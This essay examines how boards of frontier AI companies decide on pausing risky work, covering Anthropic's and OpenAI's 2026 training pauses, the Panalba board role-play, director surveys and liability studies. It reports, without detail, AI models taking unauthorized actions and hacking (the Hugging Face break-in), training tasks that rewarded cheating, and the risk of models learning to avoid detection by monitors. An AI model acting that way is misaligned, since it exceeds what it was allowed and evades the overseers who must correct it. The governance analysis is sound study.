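Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running cyber tests on its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own. It also suspended the riskier reinforcement learning tasks for those models for several weeks, while the rest of its training continued. The company told Axios that the suspension gave it time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

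Most of the work resumed once Anthropic had a system that could block a suspicious action, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic adapted the system for training so that it would not teach the model to avoid detection. Outside testers had to accept new rules on isolating and supervising models. At the end of August, some high-risk training tasks were still on hold pending staff review or better monitoring. These conditions are better than a pause of fixed length because each restart depends on a particular fix.

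Anthropic had not always been open about the pause. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed a pause that had lasted several weeks and may well have been under way on August 19. The two statements are just about consistent, since Anthropic suspended only its riskier tasks while OpenAI stopped a broader class of training. But a customer or investor who heard only the earlier statement would have thought Anthropic had carried on as normal.

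The company had made other sacrifices before the incidents. In April, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month because staff could no longer check new ones fast enough. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for faults, such as rewarding cheating or being impossible to complete, and used them again only after fixing them. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features. Teams could return to their old work only after meeting set criteria, and most had done so by early summer.

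Anthropic credits its security team with starting the April effort. It doesn't mention the directors when describing either that effort or the later pause. The effort mostly took skilled people's time, which is harder to see in a company's accounts than idle computers. If 150 engineers had each spent two months on it, Anthropic would have given up 25 engineer-years of product development. But the product teams needed better security too, because a serious theft or break-in could have stopped their work for longer.

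Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, welcomed both companies' pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). His complaint also applies to boards. Directors can budget for a pause if they know what will trigger it and what will end it. When staff design those conditions after an incident, directors have little choice but to accept the executives' judgment of how long the pause should last.

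### Whether liability was a reason

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publicly cited the risk of paying damages as a reason for these decisions. In 2023, OpenAI's directors cited Altman's lack of candour. The companies later cited dangerous abilities, weak security and models' misbehaviour. Anthropic did have a legal reason for the June suspension, but it was obeying an order, not estimating what a court might award.

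The companies' silence about liability is only weak evidence that it did not matter. A company that said it was pausing to avoid lawsuits would be admitting that it had foreseen the harm, and claimants could use that against it. OpenAI's directors have another reason not to cite lawsuits, because its charter forbids them to consider stockholders' financial interests when they make safety decisions. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan thought they were competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers. If so, caution was partly an opportunity too.

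The timing of OpenAI's two pauses does not show whether concern about liability motivated them. Families and the state of Florida had sued the company over ChatGPT before the summer pause, so its lawyers were already thinking about liability. The non-profit LASST sued over the Hugging Face break-in on September 29, after OpenAI had announced its second pause, but the company could easily have expected such a suit since July. Lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Fear of damages, fear of regulation and honest concern about the models would all have been reasons to pause.

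Litigation may eventually produce evidence that distinguishes these motives. Sutskever's memo became public because Musk's lawyers questioned him under oath, almost two years after the dismissal. If the suits over Hugging Face get that far, claimants could ask for the board papers from July and August 2026, including any estimate of what continuing or stopping would cost.

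## How directors choose in experiments and surveys

AI companies do not publish their directors' votes, but researchers can study boardroom decisions by giving people an invented case and changing one part of it at a time. The main studies concern drugs, pollution and mortgages, not AI, and the participants had no money or job at stake. The studies can still show whether people decide differently when their instructions or colleagues change.

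### The Panalba experiments

By 1969 the American drug company Upjohn had been selling Panalba, an antibiotic that combined two drugs, for more than 13 years. Medical scientists estimated that it caused 14 to 22 deaths a year that were unnecessary, since equally good substitutes had no serious side effects. An expert panel unanimously recommended a ban, and the Food and Drug Administration planned to impose one. Upjohn obtained a court injunction against the agency and used political pressure. It had to withdraw Panalba from the American market in March 1970 but continued to sell it abroad.

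Armstrong's *Social Irresponsibility in Management* reports a role-play of this case. Between 1972 and 1977, groups of seven people acted as Upjohn's board and had 45 minutes to reach a decision. The participants, almost 2,000 management students and executives from ten countries, had never heard of Panalba. The chairman's role was neutral. The president's role description included two possible ways to stop the FDA, through a friendly judge or a politician. Three of the other directors, including a doctor who had prescribed the drug for years, started with a good opinion of it.

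Each board chose one of five options. Armstrong invented the losses below, in millions of dollars, to make the conflict obvious.

| Option | Stockholders' loss | Customers' loss | Employees' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall the drug at once | 20.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 22.0 |
| Stop making it, but sell what is left | 13.0 | 13.6 | 1.8 | 28.4 |
| Stop promoting it, but supply doctors who ask | 12.0 | 16.8 | 1.2 | 30.0 |
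| Keep marketing it until the ban | 11.0 | 19.6 | 1.0 | 31.6 |
| Keep marketing it and fight the ban | 4.0 | 33.8 | 0.2 | 38.0 |

Fighting the ban saves stockholders $16 million compared with a recall, but costs customers $33.8 million in uncompensated deaths and illnesses. If Upjohn had to compensate customers in full, fighting the ban would cost stockholders $37.8 million, and even a board that cared only about stockholders would recall the drug. If customers could collect less than about 45 per cent of their losses, fighting the ban would still be the cheapest option for stockholders. Capped liability can similarly make a dangerous release profitable for an AI company.

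Armstrong ran four versions of the experiment. The table shows what percentage of the boards in each version made each choice.

| Version | Number of boards | Fought the ban | Chose a middle option | Recalled the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about whose interests to serve | 57 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Board policy is to serve stockholders | 41 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Board policy is to serve everyone who contributes to the company | 57 | 23% | 65% | 12% |
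| Board includes representatives of customers, employees, suppliers and the public | 59 | 22% | 49% | 29% |

Armstrong also described the case to 71 academics, students and managers without giving them roles. Of these, 97 per cent called Upjohn's decision to fight the ban irresponsible, and only 2 per cent said that as chairman they would have made it. People evidently judge a decision more harshly from outside than when they sit on the board making it.

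In the two versions that gave weight to other people's interests, 22 per cent of the 116 boards fought the ban and 21 per cent recalled the drug. This is a large improvement, but about four in five boards still let patients keep taking a dangerous drug that had safe substitutes.

Among boards given no instruction about whose interests to serve, the 24 that saw the losses to customers and employees as well as the financial figures were no less likely to fight the ban than the 30 that saw only the financial figures. Armstrong reports that changing the directors' role without showing them those losses did not make them less likely to fight it either, but gives no separate results for this. Similarly, if an AI company's directors think their job is to serve stockholders, a risk report with a better estimate of the harm to outsiders may not change their votes.

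The version with representatives also replaced four directors with close ties to Upjohn, two of whom had favoured the drug, so some of the improvement may have come from their absence. But boards that kept all their original members and received only a new policy and the fuller figures were almost as unlikely to fight the ban. Armstrong found no statistically significant overall difference between these two versions.

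### How far the Panalba results can be trusted

The experiment removed most of the doubt that a real board would have. The simulated boards had to assume that the experts were right, that the substitutes were just as good, and that bad publicity would hardly affect profits from other products. Upjohn, by contrast, never accepted that Panalba was a bad drug. *The Case of the Detrimental Drug* (Armstrong, 1980) quotes a letter in which the company said that about thirty countries still allowed the drug and that it would fight the FDA again "because FDA was wrong".

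Directors of AI companies rarely have such clear evidence. Not knowing how bad the harm could be might make them more careful than the simulated boards, or it might make the danger easier to explain away. Some of Armstrong's participants misread the information in ways that made the harm look smaller, even though the case was unusually clear. Directors would find it easier to misread an ambiguous test result in this way.

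Armstrong tried to find out what real directors would do. In 1979 the magazine *Directors and Boards* printed the case, with invented names for the company and the drug, and asked its readers to vote. Few replied, and Armstrong published a selection of letters instead of percentages, so we can't tell how many directors held each view. The chairman of a manufacturing company would have recalled the drug. A lawyer in Rochester would have kept selling it until the ban, and thought it would also be responsible to fight the ban, because directors should look after profit and leave protecting the public to the government. The head of Toro, a maker of lawn mowers, refused to choose without much more information.

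One reader, who worked at a cancer centre, noticed that the case gave the number of deaths but not the number of patients. Twenty deaths among a thousand patients would be far worse than twenty among a million. Similarly, directors of an AI company who hear that a model took three unauthorised actions need to know how many chances it had to take them.

Most of the participants were students, although executives did only slightly better. Among boards not told whose interests to serve, 73 per cent of those from advanced management courses fought the ban, as did 81 per cent of the student boards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results also come from a single research programme. Armstrong ran about 40 per cent of the groups, but groups that other people ran made similar choices.

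Wilhelm, in *Financial Decision Making*, found a similar weakness. Twenty-five students formed three boards of a fictional mortgage lender, and a local bank president played its chief executive. All three recognised beforehand that the chief executive had misled the public and the rating agencies about the company's loans, but none corrected this once he began to argue. Some students had taken a class on ethical decisions and others a class on common errors of judgment, including excessive obedience, but neither class made much difference. Three boards are too few to support a general conclusion, and the students knew much less about banking than the man they were supposed to supervise. Outside directors often have the same disadvantage when executives explain an AI model to them.

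Wilhelm also describes a 2006 experiment by Gonzalez, Modernell and Paris in which a chief executive voted first and two outside directors followed. When the first outside director agreed with the chief executive, the second tended to go along, even against his or her own inclination. As a simple safeguard, an AI company could have directors write down their views before any executive speaks.

### Experienced directors and their legal duty

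Rose (2007), in *Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility*, tested 34 directors of large American companies, who had served on an average of six boards. Half answered as directors of a listed company and half as partners in a private firm.

The directors considered two cases. In one, a temporary gap in federal rules let the company cut down some of the last old forest in Oregon. In the other, a plastics factory released an unregulated toxin that, according to recent studies, was as dangerous as a regulated one. In both cases, the directors were told that protecting the public would reduce profits even after allowing for the company's reputation.

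| Role | Would spare the forest | Would reduce the toxin |
|---|---|---|
| Company director | 1 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
| Partner | 7 of 17 | 14 of 17 |

In interviews afterwards, all the participants recognised the ethical problem. Almost everyone who had answered as a director cited a legal duty to stockholders, and most of them found the harm upsetting. Rose concludes that more ethics training would change few of these decisions, because directors would still believe the law required them to put stockholders first.

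The law may not fully explain the difference. Partners who pay to reduce pollution are spending their own money, while directors are spending other people's, and a conscientious person might treat the two differently regardless of the law. Some partners may also have given answers that made them look good. When Rose asked how most other partners would vote on the toxin, only 8 of the 17 expected a vote to reduce it. Even so, the gap between 2 and 14 is much too large to be chance, and it appeared among people who sit on real boards.

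Under the business judgment rule, these directors probably faced less risk of personal liability than they thought, but they were right that an ordinary company's board would find it hard to justify a permanent loss to stockholders. If Rose's explanation is correct, directors of public benefit corporations such as Anthropic and OpenAI should be more willing to hold back a dangerous model, provided they understand and believe their charters.

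### How Swedish directors resolved real court cases

In *Shareholders and Stakeholders*, Adams, Licht and Sagiv (2011) surveyed the directors and chief executives of every listed company in Sweden. They received answers from 502 directors (a 37 per cent response rate) and from 126 chief executives and their deputies (30 per cent).

The survey disguised four conflicts that had reached American or British courts:

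- Henry Ford wanted to use his company's surplus to benefit customers instead of paying it out to stockholders.
- A British newspaper company that was closing down wanted to give its employees more than it owed them.
- The film company MGM was close to insolvency, and selling assets cheaply to pay stockholders would have hurt its creditors.
- The owner of the Chicago Cubs baseball team refused to hold night games, partly to protect the neighbourhood around the stadium.

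The directors rated their agreement with each side from 1 to 6. Adams and colleagues combined most of the answers into a score for how strongly each director favoured stockholders. The average was 4.19, somewhat above the midpoint of 3.5.

Directors' personal values accounted for about 21 per cent of the variation in these scores. People who cared more about power, achievement and independence tended to favour stockholders, while those who cared more about the welfare of all people and of nature tended to favour others. Owning shares in a company they directed made no significant difference. This is only weak evidence that large stakes would not sway AI directors, because the survey recorded whether people owned shares but not how many, and the decisions were hypothetical and could not affect the shares' value.

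Sweden also lets unions appoint some directors, who have the same legal duties as the rest. Being a union appointee accounted for another 16 per cent of the variation. In the newspaper case, union directors rated the employees' side 4.8 and the stockholders' side 2.6, while other directors and chief executives rated the employees' side about 2.3 and the stockholders' side above 5. Union directors still favoured stockholders over customers and over the neighbourhood, though by less than their colleagues did. Directors whom trustees appoint to protect an AI company's mission might likewise defend the part of it they know best and side with stockholders on the rest.

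Directors' public principles were a poor guide to their decisions. For the company's website, all groups preferred a statement about serving everybody to one about serving stockholders alone. Yet most sided with stockholders when they had to choose, even in the baseball case, where the American court had let the board favour the neighbourhood. Allowing directors to protect outsiders may therefore achieve little if they do not want to do so.

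That seems to conflict with Rose's finding that directors follow what they believe the law requires. Adams and Licht later surveyed 1,100 directors from 55 countries who served on boards in 23 countries. *Shareholderism Around the World* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that the directors' values and the culture they grew up in helped predict their answers, but whether the company's country had a common-law or civil-law system did not. Directors who worked outside the country where they grew up were more willing to favour people other than stockholders. An earlier version, *Shareholders and stakeholders around the world*, covered about 900 directors and found one legal difference, with directors favouring stockholders less in countries that protected creditors more strongly.

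The two findings are compatible because Rose changed what directors believed the law required in a particular vote, and a country's legal tradition is a very rough measure of that belief. OpenAI's charter rule against weighing profit on safety issues is much more specific than a legal tradition, but none of these surveys tested such a rule. The surveys do suggest that whoever appoints an AI company's directors should ask candidates how they resolved past conflicts, as well as whether they support the mission.

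### Whether the threat of lawsuits changes what companies do

Participants in an experiment cannot be sued for a bad decision, so economists have studied legal changes that made lawsuits against real companies more or less likely. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 American states adopted universal demand laws, which require stockholders to ask the board to sue before bringing a derivative suit. Boards seldom want to sue their own members, so these laws made derivative suits much harder to bring.

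Lin, Liu and Manso (2018), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation*, compared how companies changed after their state adopted the law with how others changed over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. In the published version, they also matched the affected companies with similar ones. Companies that the law protected spent more on research and produced more patents in fields that were new to them. Their patents were also more influential and more valuable.

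This supports the argument that directors who fear lawsuits turn down risks that stockholders would like them to take. Chu and Zhao (2015), in *The Dark Side of Shareholder Litigation*, found that the same laws were followed by better takeovers, as judged by the buyers' share prices and later performance. But according to *Does shareholder litigation affect the corporate information environment?*, the laws also made share prices a less accurate guide to companies' prospects, because companies changed how they invested.

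None of these results measures harm to outsiders. If a frontier developer responded to a weaker threat of stockholder suits by starting a larger and more dangerous training run, its extra research spending would count as a success in this kind of study. A similar law might also affect frontier developers less, because exculpation clauses can already protect their directors from damages.

Lawsuits by injured customers are closer to the liability an AI company would face for a harmful model. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, combined records of lawsuits against leading medical device makers with records of their new products. After patients sued over a type of device, both the companies they sued and other companies making that type introduced fewer new products. Galasso and Luo found no such decline in other types of device, and no slowdown in patenting.

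The companies therefore seem to have become more cautious about selling products but not to have cut back on invention. If AI developers reacted the same way, lawsuits over chatbots would delay the release of new companion apps but have little effect on training, so they would not prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face. A count of new devices does not separate useful products from dangerous ones, so lawsuits could discourage both.

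Liability can also stop a product by driving away a supplier. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a sudden rise in legal risk for American companies that sold polymers, such as plastics, to makers of medical implants. Again using difference-in-differences, they found that implant innovation fell sharply but the suppliers' own patenting did not change significantly. A supplier may earn very little from the plastic in one implant and still face an expensive lawsuit if the implant fails, so it can be safer to stop selling to that industry.

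Frontier developers also depend on suppliers, mostly for chips and computing capacity. Those suppliers earn much more from AI than a polymer company earned from implants, so they would be slower to leave. But if courts made them pay for damage that a bankrupt developer could not cover, the suppliers might demand safety tests before renting out capacity for a large training run, or refuse the riskiest runs. The developer's board could then vote to continue but lack the computing capacity to do so.
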